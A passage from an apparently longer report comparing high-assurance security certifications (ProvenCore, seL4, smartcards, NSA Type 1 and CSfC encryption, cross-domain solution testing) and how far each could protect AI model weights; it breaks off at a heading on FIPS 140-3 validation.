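ProvenCore shows that an operating system can be certified at EAL7 if it is small enough. Many Arm processors have a "secure world", a protected mode in which a device can handle keys and passwords out of reach of its main operating system. ProvenCore, from the French company ProvenRun (formerly Prove & Run), runs in this mode. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified version 1.0 at EAL7 in May 2019 after an evaluation by the laboratory Trusted Labs (ANSSI, 2019). According to ProvenRun, no other operating system had reached that level, and the few certified competitors for mobile devices had reached only EAL2+. A year later, Jaenicke told Aviation Today that Green Hills Software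 had the only operating system at EAL6 or above, which overlooked ProvenCore.

The developers planned for proof from the beginning. *ProvenCore* (2015), an early paper on the project, says they wrote both the system and its specification in a single language, Smart. Software then generated C code from the Smart models. The main properties are that one process cannot read or change another's data without permission. ProvenRun's *Securing the “Secure World”* describes a chain of proofs from the security policy through the design to the final C code. EAL7 does not require the proofs to reach the C code, so the certificate alone doesn't confirm that they do. To keep the proof manageable, ProvenRun put drivers and file systems outside the kernel, where they run without special privileges.

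The project was still in progress when the 2015 paper appeared, and the certificate came at least four years later. The certificate seems to have lapsed, since none of the EAL7 certificates that Common Criteria listed as current in July 2025 dated from 2019. ProvenRun has since gained certificates under lighter schemes for ProvenCore-M, a version for smaller processors, and lists an EAL5+ evaluation as pending.

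ProvenRun's *Strengthening HPC Platforms* reports that the French computer maker Eviden chose ProvenCore for the baseboard management controller of a supercomputer for AI and scientific work. This controller is a small computer on the server's circuit board that can start, monitor and update the machine, which makes it attractive to attackers. ProvenRun describes the software there as "CC EAL7 certified", but the certificate covers only version 1.0. The controller must also remain compatible with OpenBMC, a much larger open-source management system that the certificate doesn't cover. Eviden's controller probably has a better foundation than an ordinary one, but the controller as a whole isn't certified.

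### seL4, a proof without a certificate

The best-known proof of an operating-system kernel came from researchers in Australia rather than from a certification scheme. They built seL4, a general-purpose microkernel (a kernel that leaves as many functions as possible to ordinary programs), and used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that its C code behaves as its specification requires.

In 2009 the team reported that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing it took a little over two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including roughly nine for tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Adding a simple system call (a request that programs can make to the kernel) took a day, and proving the kernel correct again took less than a person-week. A set of large features that affected many parts of the kernel took another one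 and a half to two person-years of proof. Even for a program this small, a monthly release schedule could therefore work for small changes but not for large ones.

*seL4*, a later paper on the kernel, extends the proof to information flow, a property close to the one claimed for INTEGRITY-178B. The paper states its assumptions openly, and its evidence overlaps little with the evidence from the American evaluation.

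| Part of the system | Evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B | Proof of seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code in C | Tests of every instruction and branch | Machine-checked proof |
| Processor | Named model, inside the evaluated product | Assumed to be correct |
| Start-up code | Covered by the evaluation | Assumed to be correct |
| Covert timing channels | Developer's analysis, with settings to limit them | Outside the proof |
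| Attacks by outside experts | NSA penetration test | None |

seL4 itself appears to have no Common Criteria certificate. To get one, a sponsor would have to pay a laboratory and supply evidence about manuals, delivery, development sites and a particular processor, none of which follows from the proof. Conversely, NIAP's certificate gives no mathematical guarantee about the C code of INTEGRITY-178B. A developer with weights to protect would want both kinds of evidence, and would have to pay for each separately.

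### Smartcards and the reuse of evidence

The diode, INTEGRITY-178B and ProvenCore are small for their type, do one narrow job and change slowly. They also have buyers, mostly in defence and other critical industries, who will pay for assurance and wait years for it. Smartcard chips, the processors in bank cards and passports, seem to be an exception because manufacturers renew them often, yet chips and cards dominate the list of certified products. About 30% of the EAL6+ certificates current in July 2025 dated from 2024.

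The chips are still small and narrow in purpose. ANSSI certified a typical Samsung model at EAL6+ in 2019, according to sec-certs. It is a 16-bit microcontroller, very simple by modern standards, with optional software for encryption and digital signatures. The "+" means only that there is an additional description of how the design protects itself. The security claims in this field mostly concern physical attacks. A thief who has the card should not be able to extract its keys by probing the circuits, disturbing the power supply or measuring electrical signals.

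The claims hardly change from one chip to the next. Samsung's security target for a related chip family (2021) had reached version 7.0 and still followed a 2007 protection profile that chip makers share. The profile assumes, among other things, that the companies that later package the chips and load software onto them keep them secure. A single document can also cover many products. Infineon's *Security Target Lite* (2026) covers eleven chip variants.

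Evaluators also avoid repeating work on the layers of a card. In 2002, French officials certified a card from Oberthur Card Systems that combined its own software with another company's chip. *Rapport de certification 2002/06* (2002) shows that one laboratory evaluated the card while another was responsible for the chip, including its maintenance. The card's evaluation ran alongside its development from September 2000 to April 2002, so the laboratory did not have to wait for a finished product.

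Factories can have their own certificates. ANSSI (2019) certified a site of Smartflex Technology, a supplier to the industry, and product developers can reuse the results in their own evaluations. Without such a certificate, a laboratory might audit the same building again for each customer's chip.

Reuse is also possible at the top level. In the 2000s the card maker Gemalto completed a French evaluation of a Java Card product, a smartcard that runs small programs called applets. Nguyen, who worked on the project, reported that the product met all the development requirements at their EAL7 grade, with models and proofs in the theorem prover Coq. This did not make it an EAL7 product, because other requirements could be at lower grades. The proofs show that the card can safely run any applet that has passed a standard check of its code. If a new applet passes this check, a bank can add it without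 a new proof of the platform.

So frequently renewed chips can be certified at EAL6, but only when each new chip keeps most of the old design and all of the old claims, and sales in the millions spread the cost of the evaluation. Reused evidence can also go out of date. The laboratory had to do a complete new vulnerability analysis for the Fox diode, even though the security parts were the same. AI hardware makers could adopt shared profiles and factory certificates fairly easily, but to reuse evidence about GPU firmware design, they would first have to isolate a small security core that stays the same between releases.

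## NSA approval of encryption products

US agencies give little weight to the EAL6 and EAL7 certificates that European countries issue. For equipment that encrypts classified data, they rely on the National Security Agency (NSA), which has two routes to approval. The NSA certifies Type 1 products itself, often after helping to specify them. In the other route, Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), an agency encrypts its data twice, using commercial products that private laboratories have tested. The NSA now considers CSfC first and keeps Type 1 for needs that commercial products cannot meet.

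### Who can start a Type 1 project

A company can propose a product to the NSA. The NSA web page *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program*, archived in 2012, describes the steps ("COMSEC" is short for communications security). The company answers a questionnaire and, if there is a business case, submits a detailed proposal, which the NSA reviews for technology and market. The company also takes part in the security evaluation, which starts only after the NSA has accepted the product and signed a legal agreement. The NSA has limited resources and chooses the products that best meet national needs, so a company cannot get an evaluation just by paying for it, as it can at a Common Criteria laboratory.

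A government agency with an unusual need can also start a project. The NSA's *User Partnership Program*, archived the same year, describes an arrangement in which the agency hires and pays a company to develop the product. The NSA sets the security requirements with the agency's programme manager, checks the product against them, and authorizes it for its intended use. The NSA can also commission a product itself.

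When the NSA sets the requirements before design begins, the company is less likely to finish a product that can never pass. But the NSA then judges a product that it specified and may have paid for. It has a strong reason to want the equipment to be secure, because the equipment protects US government secrets, but outsiders cannot check its judgement.

AI companies often cannot buy NSA-approved Type 1 encryption devices. According to the defence supplier Curtiss-Wright, these devices are available to US government users, their contractors and some federally sponsored non-government bodies, subject to export rules. An AI company working on a classified contract might qualify, but one that only wanted to protect its own model weights probably would not.

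### What the NSA examines

The detailed requirements for Type 1 are mostly classified, so Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023) covers only public information about them. The broad subjects are fairly well known. Curtiss-Wright explains that good cryptography must be combined with physical security and control of emissions, and Mercury Systems, another supplier, lists key management, tamper resistance and protection against software that impersonates a user. This table gives examples of the kind of flaw that matters under each heading.

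| Subject | Example of a flaw | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | A weak algorithm, or a good one with a coding error | Some algorithms, such as AES; others are classified |
| Fail-safe design | One broken part lets unencrypted data out | The general aim |
| Tamper resistance | A thief can open the case and read the keys before the device erases them | The general aim |
| Compromising emissions | An eavesdropper can reconstruct data from stray radio or electrical signals | The general aim, but not the full limits |
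| Software | Malicious code can switch off the encryption | The general aim |
| Keys | Someone can predict a key, or copy it on the way to the device | Names and general purpose of the government's key systems |
| Manufacture | A worker or supplier can substitute an altered part | The general aim |

The specific requirements seem to be in the Information Assurance Security Requirements Directive. The NSA mentions it publicly to explain that the profiles for commercial products do not draw on it.

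This secrecy makes Type 1 hard to compare with other schemes, as it has no public equivalent of the attack scores in Common Criteria. The NSA breaks foreign governments' codes as well as protecting US ones, so it probably knows far more than a commercial laboratory about how a state would attack an encryptor. Its tests may well be the most relevant to SL5, but an AI company without access to the requirements could not verify that.

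### One encryptor from contract to certificate

General Dynamics' KG-530 encrypted data on the government's optical networks at 40 gigabits per second. Route Fifty (2009) reported its early history, and General Dynamics announced the later steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2008 | General Dynamics starts work on a prototype |
| February 2009 | It receives samples of a new chip from Altera |
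| May 2009 | The prototype runs |
| July 2009 | The company wins a $7.6 million NSA contract |
| May 2011 | It announces that the NSA has certified the KG-530 |
| December 2015 | It announces the end of production |

General Dynamics C4 Systems (2011) announced that the NSA had certified the device for information up to Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information 22 months after the contract. The process was quick partly because the company had already shown the agency a working prototype. Its vice president Mike Guzelian told Route Fifty that the remaining development was "a matter of turning the crank". Counting the prototype, the project took almost three years.

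General Dynamics also saved time by using a field-programmable gate array, a commercial chip whose circuits the customer can configure. Guzelian called custom chips very expensive and slow to develop. The array also made it possible to change the encryption algorithm without new hardware.

The dates do not show how much of the 22 months the NSA spent on its evaluation, but a smaller encryptor, the TACLANE-Nano, gives some indication. General Dynamics Mission Systems expected to submit it in the last quarter of 2018 (General Dynamics Mission Systems, 2018) and announced its certification in October 2019 (General Dynamics Mission Systems, 2019). If the company kept to its plan, the NSA took between nine months and a year.

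The KG-530 then stayed in production for about four and a half years. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *KG-530 High Speed SONET Encryptor* directs customers to the TACLANE-10G, whose name suggests that it runs at a quarter of the KG-530's speed.

Newer projects are aimed at data centres. General Dynamics Mission Systems (2022) announced an NSA contract for an encryptor that handles 400 gigabits per second, fast enough to send a terabyte of weights in 20 seconds. The NSA had certified a 10-gigabit model in the same family by October 2023, when the company said in *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) that the faster models would "soon follow". The company does not appear to have announced certification of the 400-gigabit model since. Viasat also has a contract to develop and certify an encryptor for government cloud data centres, where an earlier Viasat model has been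 in use since 2017. Type 1 equipment could therefore protect the links between AI sites, though the draft SL5 standard leaves open whether it will be required or whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 will be enough.

Suppliers often say Type 1 certification takes "multiple years and millions of dollars", as an article in Military Embedded Systems promoting a Curtiss-Wright product puts it. *Government urges defense companies to keep pace with rapid changes* (Keenan, 2019) gives a figure of more than three years. Keenan worked for Mercury, and both Mercury and Curtiss-Wright sell products for CSfC, so both companies gain from making Type 1 look slow.

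NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2012) supports the "multiple years" claim, stating that the traditional process often took four to five years. But that includes building and delivering a product for the government, so certification was only part of the delay. There is less evidence on cost. The KG-530 contract was worth millions, but it paid for developing a whole product, and the NSA does not seem to publish the cost of certification alone.

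### Protection profiles in place of EALs

CSfC depends on NIAP (the National Information Assurance Partnership), which now has products tested against protection profiles instead of grading them by EAL. Two makers of VPN gateways, which encrypt traffic between networks, can make different claims in their security targets and still receive the same EAL. NIAP instead requires both to comply exactly with the profile, which also specifies the tests. The NSA describes these evaluations as "achievable, repeatable and testable". Buyers can compare products more easily, and laboratories have less room to reach different verdicts on the same product.

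These advantages probably explain most of the change. The other likely reason is the time and money high-level evaluations took, since cost also helped end the separation-kernel profile. According to the NSA, a NIAP evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180. The time depends on the product's size, how much evidence the company still has to produce, and whether a laboratory is available.

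The limit excludes the company's preparation, which can be considerable. Keenan repeats a rumour that more than half of the companies that start on Common Criteria drop out because it is too difficult. The NSA also warns that evaluations in other countries may take longer.

In six months, a laboratory cannot do the work that went into INTEGRITY-178B. It can show that a VPN gateway rejects a forged certificate and uses the right algorithms, but this is much weaker evidence that the code contains no undiscovered flaw. NIAP evaluation is also still slow by the standards of AI infrastructure. A driver that changes every month would go through about three versions during a 90-day evaluation.

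### From component to registered solution

CSfC makes up for the lighter testing by adding a second product. The maker of an encrypted storage drive, for example, builds it to the relevant profile and pays a laboratory to test it. NIAP then reviews the results and issues a certificate. NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* also requires a FIPS certificate for the drive's cryptography. Some features that are optional in a NIAP profile are mandatory for CSfC, so a maker who overlooks them can have a certified drive that the programme will not accept.

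The maker then completes a questionnaire and signs an agreement with the NSA that includes a promise to fix vulnerabilities promptly. The NSA adds the drive to its Components List, which it updates every two or three weeks. In July 2026, one supplier, Spectra Defense Technologies (2026), reported NIAP certification of the disk-encryption software in several rugged computer systems. *Spectra's Ruggedized Systems Achieve NSA CSfC Certifications for Dual-Layer Encryption* (2026) reported NSA certifications in November. If the announcements concern the same systems, the NSA step took less than four months.

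A listed drive is not approved to protect classified data by itself. An agency has to use it in a design that the NSA calls a capability package, which describes how the layers fit together and how to configure them, but doesn't name brands. The four packages cover links between sites, campus wireless networks, mobile devices, and stored data. In the stored-data design, the agency might combine the encrypted drive with separate software that encrypts the same files again. Other designs need more parts. AFCEA, an association for the defence communications industry, says a proper installation needs at least half a dozen components.

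The agency tests the finished system, which the NSA calls a solution. The agency's authorizing official, who accepts the risk of running the solution, signs a registration form and sends it to the NSA with a compliance checklist and network diagrams. A solution that departs from the published design goes to a review board. Once the NSA is satisfied, it registers the solution, usually for one year. To renew the registration, the agency has to comply with the latest version of the package.

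The NSA advertises CSfC as a way to field secure communications "in months, not years". That covers building and approving a solution from components already on the list, but not the time to write a profile, evaluate each product and design the package. The comparison favors CSfC, because the four to five years for older government equipment included developing the product. Still, an agency that finds everything it needs on the list avoids those years.

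An AI company would gain less. The packages protect data that is moving or stored, so they do not cover the decrypted weights a GPU uses while running a model. The stored-data package protects a device only while it is off or nobody has logged in. The programme is also meant for US government bodies. A private company could buy the same products and copy the published design, but it could not normally register the result. Its staff would need a security clearance and access to a classified network to read the NSA's assessment of the remaining risks.

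### The case for two layers

Two sites connected under CSfC send their data through one encrypted tunnel inside another, so an attacker who breaks the outer tunnel finds only more encrypted data. Suppose the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking any one layer in a year. If the two failures are independent, the chance of breaking both is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. To match this, a single product would have to be 20 times less likely to be broken than either layer. This is a strong argument for using two ordinary products, which agencies can buy now, instead of one exceptional product that takes years to develop.

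The calculation works only if breaking one layer makes the other no more likely to fail. Suppose both products use the same encryption library, and there is a 1% chance that the attacker knows a flaw in it that opens both. Each layer still has a 5% chance of failing in total, so the chance that a layer fails for some other reason, when the library holds, is about 4.04%. The probability of losing both layers is then

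0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 0.0116

or about one in 86. The library accounts for only a fifth of each layer's failures, but it makes the loss of both nearly five times as likely as the simple calculation suggests.

Adding layers does little to reduce the risk from a flaw they all share. If each of the eight layers in RAND's benchmark had a 5% chance of failing, and they failed independently, all eight would fail together about four times in 100 billion. If there were also a 1% chance of a flaw common to all eight, the risk of them all failing would stay above 1%, however good the layers were otherwise.

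A shared supplier has the same effect if it can tamper with a chip or an update that both products use. So does a shared algorithm, and the NSA requires both tunnels to use the same approved suite. In that suite, AES-256 encrypts the data, and a few older methods, such as RSA, let the two ends agree on keys. A mathematical advance against AES would expose both layers at once. The NSA claims only that the two-layer approach reduces the likelihood of a single vulnerability opening both layers. Keenan writes that it "eliminates the likelihood", although both layers in the article use AES-256.

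Even products with nothing in common can fail together, because an attacker who can break one is more likely to be able to break the other. Suppose a system with two layers of encryption faces one of 20 equally likely attackers. Nineteen have a 1% chance of breaking each layer, and the twentieth, an intelligence service, has an 81% chance. The average chance of breaking each layer is 5%. Even if the layers fail independently for each attacker, the intelligence service has a 66% chance (0.81²) of breaking both. The average chance of losing both layers is therefore 3.3%, about 13 times the 0.25% estimate from multiplying the two 5% averages.

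The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever attackers differ greatly in skill. A second layer cuts the nineteen weaker attackers' chance of success from 1% to 0.01%, but it only cuts the chance for the intelligence service, the kind of attacker SL5 is about, from 81% to 66%. To stop such attackers, each layer must be very good, which again requires the kind of evidence that NIAP's short evaluations do not supply.

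The NSA tries to keep the encryption layers independent. It originally required products from two manufacturers, but now also accepts two products from one manufacturer if the company shows that they differ enough. The company must document what the products share, including their cryptographic hardware, operating systems, libraries and development teams. The main code must be significantly different, and the supply-chain risk must be no greater than with two separate companies. According to Military Embedded Systems, Curtiss-Wright designed a storage device with both layers in one box.

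The rule is looser when the two layers come from different manufacturers, which the NSA still accepts as enough to make them independent. But many companies build on the same open-source libraries, so products from two companies could share the flaw in the example above. Separate supply-chain checks on each component might not reveal the overlap. An AI company that copied the two-layer design would do better to require the fuller documentation in every case.

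### Evidence, cost and responsibility

| | Type 1 | CSfC |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The NSA's own evaluation, against mostly secret requirements | Laboratory tests against public profiles, an NSA design, and the agency's own tests |
| Time | 22 months from contract to certificate for the KG-530; often four to five years to deliver older products | Up to 180 days to evaluate a component, then months to field a solution |
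| Cost | $7.6 million for the KG-530 contract; no public price for certification | Makers pay for laboratory tests; agencies buy and run at least two layers |
| Remaining risk | The NSA vouches for the product; the agency's official accepts the risk of the site | The NSA accepts the risk in the design; the agency's official accepts the risk of the installation |

NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified* (2017) describes three approvals in the CSfC program: NIAP validates the components, a senior national official approves the design, and the authorizing official of the agency using the system approves the connection. The NSA accepts the risk that a published design is unsafe, while the agency using it is responsible if an administrator configures it wrongly.

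Type 1 suppliers present this as a disadvantage. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *High Assurance Encryption Secures Your Critical Missions* warns of the "shared risk model" and of the extra cost and delay that two layers add to network traffic. The company sells Type 1 equipment, but its point about delay is fair, especially for traffic between AI sites. CSfC has an advantage where equipment might be captured. If an enemy shoots down a drone, for example, losing a commercial product is less serious than losing a Type 1 device, according to AFCEA.

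Outside government, nobody takes on the NSA's share of the risk, so a private AI company that installed the same products would bear the risk in their design as well as in their installation.

### Processors and accelerators

Both routes approve equipment that contains processors, but the approval does not extend to other uses of those processors. The NSA certified the KG-530 encryptor, which contained a commercial Altera chip, but installing the same chip in a server would not make the server Type 1. CSfC likewise allows approved phones and laptops, which contain general-purpose processors, only for the tasks that a capability package describes.

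The NSA has certified at least one microprocessor in its own right, a small Rockwell Collins chip called the AAMP7G. Rockwell Collins is the avionics company whose engineers also did proofs for INTEGRITY-178B. After the company proved that the chip's partitions were separate, the NSA approved it in 2005 for keeping data of different classifications apart. The approval was for separation rather than encryption, so it belonged to neither route.

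It is harder to establish whether either route has ever covered an AI accelerator, because a Type 1 approval could be secret. For CSfC, a GPU maker would need a suitable protection profile and a capability package that gave the chip a role, but none of the four packages is for computing on decrypted data. Open-source cluster software would face a further obstacle, because the NSA accepts an open-source component only if a sponsor takes responsibility for it, with an approved plan for evaluation and a plan for updates.

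The NSA could write a fifth package, since it bases new ones on customer needs, but it would have trouble applying the two-layer rule. An agency can put one encryptor behind another because an encryptor can work on data that is already encrypted. An accelerator needs the weights in a form it can compute with, so a second accelerator cannot protect them from a flaw in the first.

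## Cross-domain baseline testing

A cross-domain solution connects networks of different classification, such as the Pentagon's secret and unclassified networks, and lets through only the data that a written policy allows. Encryption protects data between two sites but doesn't control which data may leave. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon briefing, describes three types. Access solutions, the most numerous, let someone on a secret network operate a computer on a less sensitive one by passing keystrokes down and screen images up. Multilevel solutions store data with a classification label on each item. Transfer solutions move files and messages from one network to another, so they matter most to anyone worried about theft.

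### One file through the filters

Suppose an analyst on a secret network wants to send a Word report containing a photograph to a colleague on an unclassified network. The route below follows the design in *X-ARBITOR* (2021), an Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet on a transfer solution the US Air Force developed. The checks in step 4 are invented examples.

1. A protocol adapter, the software that handles the connection to the secret network, receives the file. The connection ends there. Most firewalls forward network packets, but a cross-domain solution does not.
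2. The orchestration engine, which controls the file's route through the device, applies the policy for this particular flow. The policy carries a digital signature, so the engine can detect tampering.
3. The engine takes the report apart, then takes apart anything it finds inside. The photograph comes out of the Word file, and a file hidden in the photograph would come out too.
4. Each part goes through the filters for its type. One filter might search the text for classification markings, and another might rebuild the photograph without its hidden data. Cryptographic checks enforce the order of the filters, so no part can skip one.
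5. If the filters cannot judge the content, a trained person opens the report and reviews it.
6. A second adapter sends the approved report to the unclassified network.

In the other direction, the filters mainly check for malware. In both directions, they are best at checking format and known patterns. An analyst could probably get a secret past them by hiding it in the word choice of an ordinary paragraph. A device that guards model weights would have the same weakness, because an attacker inside the protected network could encode pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers.

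### Why a firewall's testing is not enough

Adam's briefing contrasts cross-domain solutions with firewalls. A firewall connects networks at the same level and blocks some of the traffic that would normally pass between them, so commercial or NIAP testing is enough. A cross-domain solution allows traffic that would normally be blocked. If it fails, an attacker may gain a route into a secret network that previously had none, so the US government runs its own tests and approvals.

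The supplier Owl Cyber Defense adds that defence and intelligence agencies treat any extra device, even a security product, as another potential vulnerability. It also says that Common Criteria laboratories mostly test a maker's own claims, whereas the government sets detailed requirements for a cross-domain solution in a particular use. Owl Cyber Defense sells these devices and advises on their assessment, and the difference is smaller for products that NIAP tests against a fixed protection profile. Even so, a maker of cross-domain solutions has much less freedom to leave an awkward function out of the test.

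### The office, the requirements and the list

The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the NSA, runs the regime. The office has operated since 2017 and gained formal status in February 2019, according to Adam. It advises agencies, writes the security requirements and oversees testing. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* adds that the office researches threats to the devices.

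Its legal basis changed in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* rescinded *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022). The earlier memorandum put the NSA's director in charge of cross-domain testing, through this office, and made agencies report on the devices they run. The director keeps the testing role but now sets requirements through an interagency committee. The new memorandum does not name the office, and it gave the committee 90 days to decide which of the earlier directives to keep.

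The requirements are called Raise the Bar. They first appeared in 2018, according to Green Hills Software, and the office updates them every year to deal with new threats and newly found vulnerabilities. They apply to every cross-domain solution that the US government operates, and to those sold abroad.

Products that pass go on the baseline list, from which Pentagon organisations must normally choose. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) sets the rules for choosing. It names the current office's predecessor, but Adam still cited it in 2024 as the policy in force. Under the policy, an organisation should first look for a shared service that another part of the Pentagon already runs. If none fits, it may install a listed device. If no listed device fits either, it may consider modifying one, and building a new product is the last resort.

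### Public design rules

The full text of Raise the Bar is on restricted government networks, but suppliers describe some of its principles publicly. They use the acronym RAIN to say that filters should be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Forcepoint's sales brief *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* interprets this as two independent filters for each type of data.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, defines independent filters as ones that use different code and different supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Two JPEG filters, for example, would use JPEG libraries from different vendors. This is stricter than the CSfC rule, under which products from two manufacturers may share a library.

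The definition still allows both filters to run on one operating system. X-ARBITOR uses Red Hat Enterprise Linux with SELinux, a feature that restricts what each program can read, change or run. SELinux can stop a compromised filter from interfering with the other, but a serious flaw in Linux itself could let an attacker disable both at once.

Hardware can protect against some of these failures. Transfer solutions can use one-way data diodes (Bachicha, 2022, *Birds of a Feather*), for which the NSA's office has a separate set of requirements. Like the certified Fox diode, these block data in the reverse direction even if an attacker controls all the software around them. They don't protect against data sent in the permitted direction, where security depends entirely on the filters.

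The Department of Defense's policy also recommends that information moving from an unclassified network to a secret one, and then to a top-secret one, pass through two different products if possible, so that an attacker would need a flaw in each.

### From sponsor to connection

A company can send a new device to a laboratory only if part of the Pentagon or an intelligence agency needs it and sponsors it. The sponsor's cross-domain staff first check whether an existing product would meet the need. The sponsor must also confirm in writing that there is money to maintain the product after listing. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization*, an undated guide to the process, says that the sponsor often pays the laboratory's fees too.

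The developer then writes design documents that show how the device will meet each requirement. Owl Cyber Defense says this is typically the longest phase, because the documents may go through many rounds of revision. The NSA's office reviews the design and assigns the device to a laboratory it has certified.

Before testing starts, the laboratory studies the documents, writes a test plan and visits the developer. A readiness review confirms that the paperwork is complete and the device works. The developer delivers the device with its software design documents, and the testers train on it. The public accounts by Owl Cyber Defense and Adam do not mention source code, though the laboratory may well receive it under the restricted rules. Common Criteria, by contrast, guarantees evaluators access to source code from EAL4 upwards.

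In the lab-based security assessment, testers both check the device's functions against the requirements and try to break it. According to the Department of Defense's policy, the NSA conducts or oversees the penetration testing of new products, in which testers look for unknown vulnerabilities and try to "circumvent or defeat the security features". The assessment produces a technical risk rating, which officials later weigh alongside the risks from the data and from the partner at the other end of the connection.

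The developer corrects the flaws, and the laboratory tests the corrections. The developer must deal with every high-risk finding before the device goes to a site, but lesser flaws can remain if the owner has a plan to fix them. The product can then go on the baseline list, although Owl Cyber Defense suggests that this sometimes happens only after the first site approves the device.

A listed device still needs a site-based security assessment. Testers check that staff have installed the approved settings and that the site supplies the protections the device relies on. A red team, which imitates a real attacker, may also try to break in. The device has to connect to live networks for this test, so the Pentagon first issues a temporary authorisation.

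The site's authorising official next decides whether to accept the risk to the site's own system. A Pentagon-wide board then decides whether to allow the connection, since a faulty device could endanger every other organisation on the same network.

| Stage | Published duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building a new product | At least two to five years | Adam, 2024 |
| Design and documents | No figure; typically the longest phase | Owl Cyber Defense, undated |
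| Lab-based assessment | Six to nine months | Owl Cyber Defense, undated |
| Corrections and retest | No separate figure | |
| Site-based assessment | No figure | |
| Temporary approval for an urgent mission | 24 to 48 hours when necessary | Department of Defense, 2015 |
| Life of a connection authorisation | Up to three years | Department of Defense, 2015 |

The Pentagon's urgent route takes two days, but officials only decide to accept a risk in that time. A laboratory assessment would take longer.

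### X-ARBITOR

X-ARBITOR is one of the few products with a public timeline. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with the contractor Peraton to replace ISSE, a transfer solution that the laboratory had supported for more than 25 years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Peraton wins a five-year, $66 million contract for cross-domain work |
| April 2019 | It introduces X-ARBITOR and plans to start the laboratory assessment that year |
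| September 2020 | The assessment starts, with completion expected around January 2021 |
| August 2021 | Peraton announces that X-ARBITOR has passed and is on the baseline list |

The contract reported in ASDNews' *Peraton Awarded $66M USAF Cross Domain Technology Follow-on Contract* (2018) also paid for support of older products and work at customers' sites, so its value does not show what X-ARBITOR cost. Peraton (2019) described the new product as a complete redesign to meet Raise the Bar. The laboratory assessment then began at least eight months late.

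The assessment also seems to have overrun. In *X-ARBITOR Cross Domain Solution Enters LBSA Testing Phase* (2020), Peraton allowed about four months for it and expected the product to be ready for use in spring 2021. Eleven and a half months passed before Peraton (2021) announced the listing. Some of that time may have gone on corrections or on waiting for the listing, but the announcements do not give a breakdown. The project took two years and eight months from contract to listing, near the short end of Adam's range, with a team that already knew the subject well.

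The product also influenced the requirements. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR*, an announcement of the listing, reports that the NSA included the product's design in Raise the Bar as one of a small number of acceptable patterns. Other developers can therefore start from an architecture that has been seriously assessed, but if the pattern contains a mistake, products that copy it will share it and still comply. As with Type 1 encryption, the government was also involved in every stage. One agency developed the product, and another wrote the requirements and ran the testing programme.

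X-ARBITOR is much more complex than the products that reached EAL7. It can connect up to 22 networks, and Peraton says it handles more than a hundred file types. Its Linux operating system is thousands of times the size of the seL4 kernel. Nobody could have examined all that code closely in a year, so the listing must be based mainly on the design, the tests and the attempts to break in. The regime can handle larger products than EAL7 can because it requires less certainty about their code.

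None of the announcements names the laboratory or the tested version, or describes the flaws that testers found. The risk rating and the price of the assessment are not public either. Pentagon policy puts the baseline list on a classified government network, so outsiders cannot easily check whether X-ARBITOR is still on it.

### A listing that can end

Product certification has no equivalent of the site assessment, which should catch problems such as a cable that bypasses the device. Adam warns device owners that they cannot "install it and forget about it". They have to install patches and actively defend the device. After the connection opens, the Department of Defense also requires an annual review and an inspection in the first year of operation, then another inspection at least every three years.

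The Pentagon can also withdraw its approval. A product moves to a "sunset list" when its maker stops supporting part of it, a newer version replaces it, or nobody needs it any more. It also moves there if officials find serious security problems and agree that users must remove or replace it immediately. Commanders can order a site to disconnect a device that endangers other networks. A Common Criteria certificate, by contrast, may stay in force until it expires.

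In practice, withdrawal can be slow. An organisation may keep an unlisted device if it obtains an exception and has a plan to replace it. The policy required the cross-domain office to report on such devices every quarter, which suggests that they were common. In 2022, four years after Raise the Bar first appeared, the White House asked agencies which funding problems were preventing them from upgrading to it. An AI developer that adopted the same approach would need the money and willingness to switch off a failing device, as well as the formal right to do so.

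### Who can use the regime

The market is small. The Air Force received one offer for the 2018 contract, according to Defense Daily. In *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection*, Boeing advertises hundreds of installed devices from more than 20 years of sales, far fewer than the number of smartcard chips sold. Raise the Bar may have shrunk the market further. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense expected it to raise costs and drive some vendors out.

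Secrecy makes it hard for newcomers to enter the field. The requirements, the test process and even the introductory guide are on government networks that most private engineers cannot reach. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of tests would help attackers look for what the tests miss. But other governments publish more. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) has a public guide to cross-domain principles for technical and general readers. An AI company could use it today to help with design, but it could not replace an assessment.

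The need for a government sponsor is the hardest obstacle for a private AI developer. The Pentagon's policy covers contractors' networks that connect to its own, so a company with a classified contract might find a sponsor for that connection. A company that only wanted to protect its own weights would have no agency to request the test, no site team to inspect the installation and no board to approve or cut the connection. It might be able to buy a listed product and use it as a tested gate at the edge of the network that holds the weights. The laboratory's findings would be useful evidence about the device if the company could see them, but the company would have to arrange and pay for all later checks itself.

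## NVIDIA's certified GPU and hypervisor

An AI developer without a government sponsor can still buy products that are already certified. NVIDIA supplies most of the accelerators in large AI clusters, and two of its products gained certificates in 2026. One covers cryptography in the H100, a data-centre GPU, and the other covers a hypervisor for cars. NVIDIA has also applied mathematical proof to some of its GPU firmware, but that work has no certificate.

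### How a FIPS 140-3 validation works

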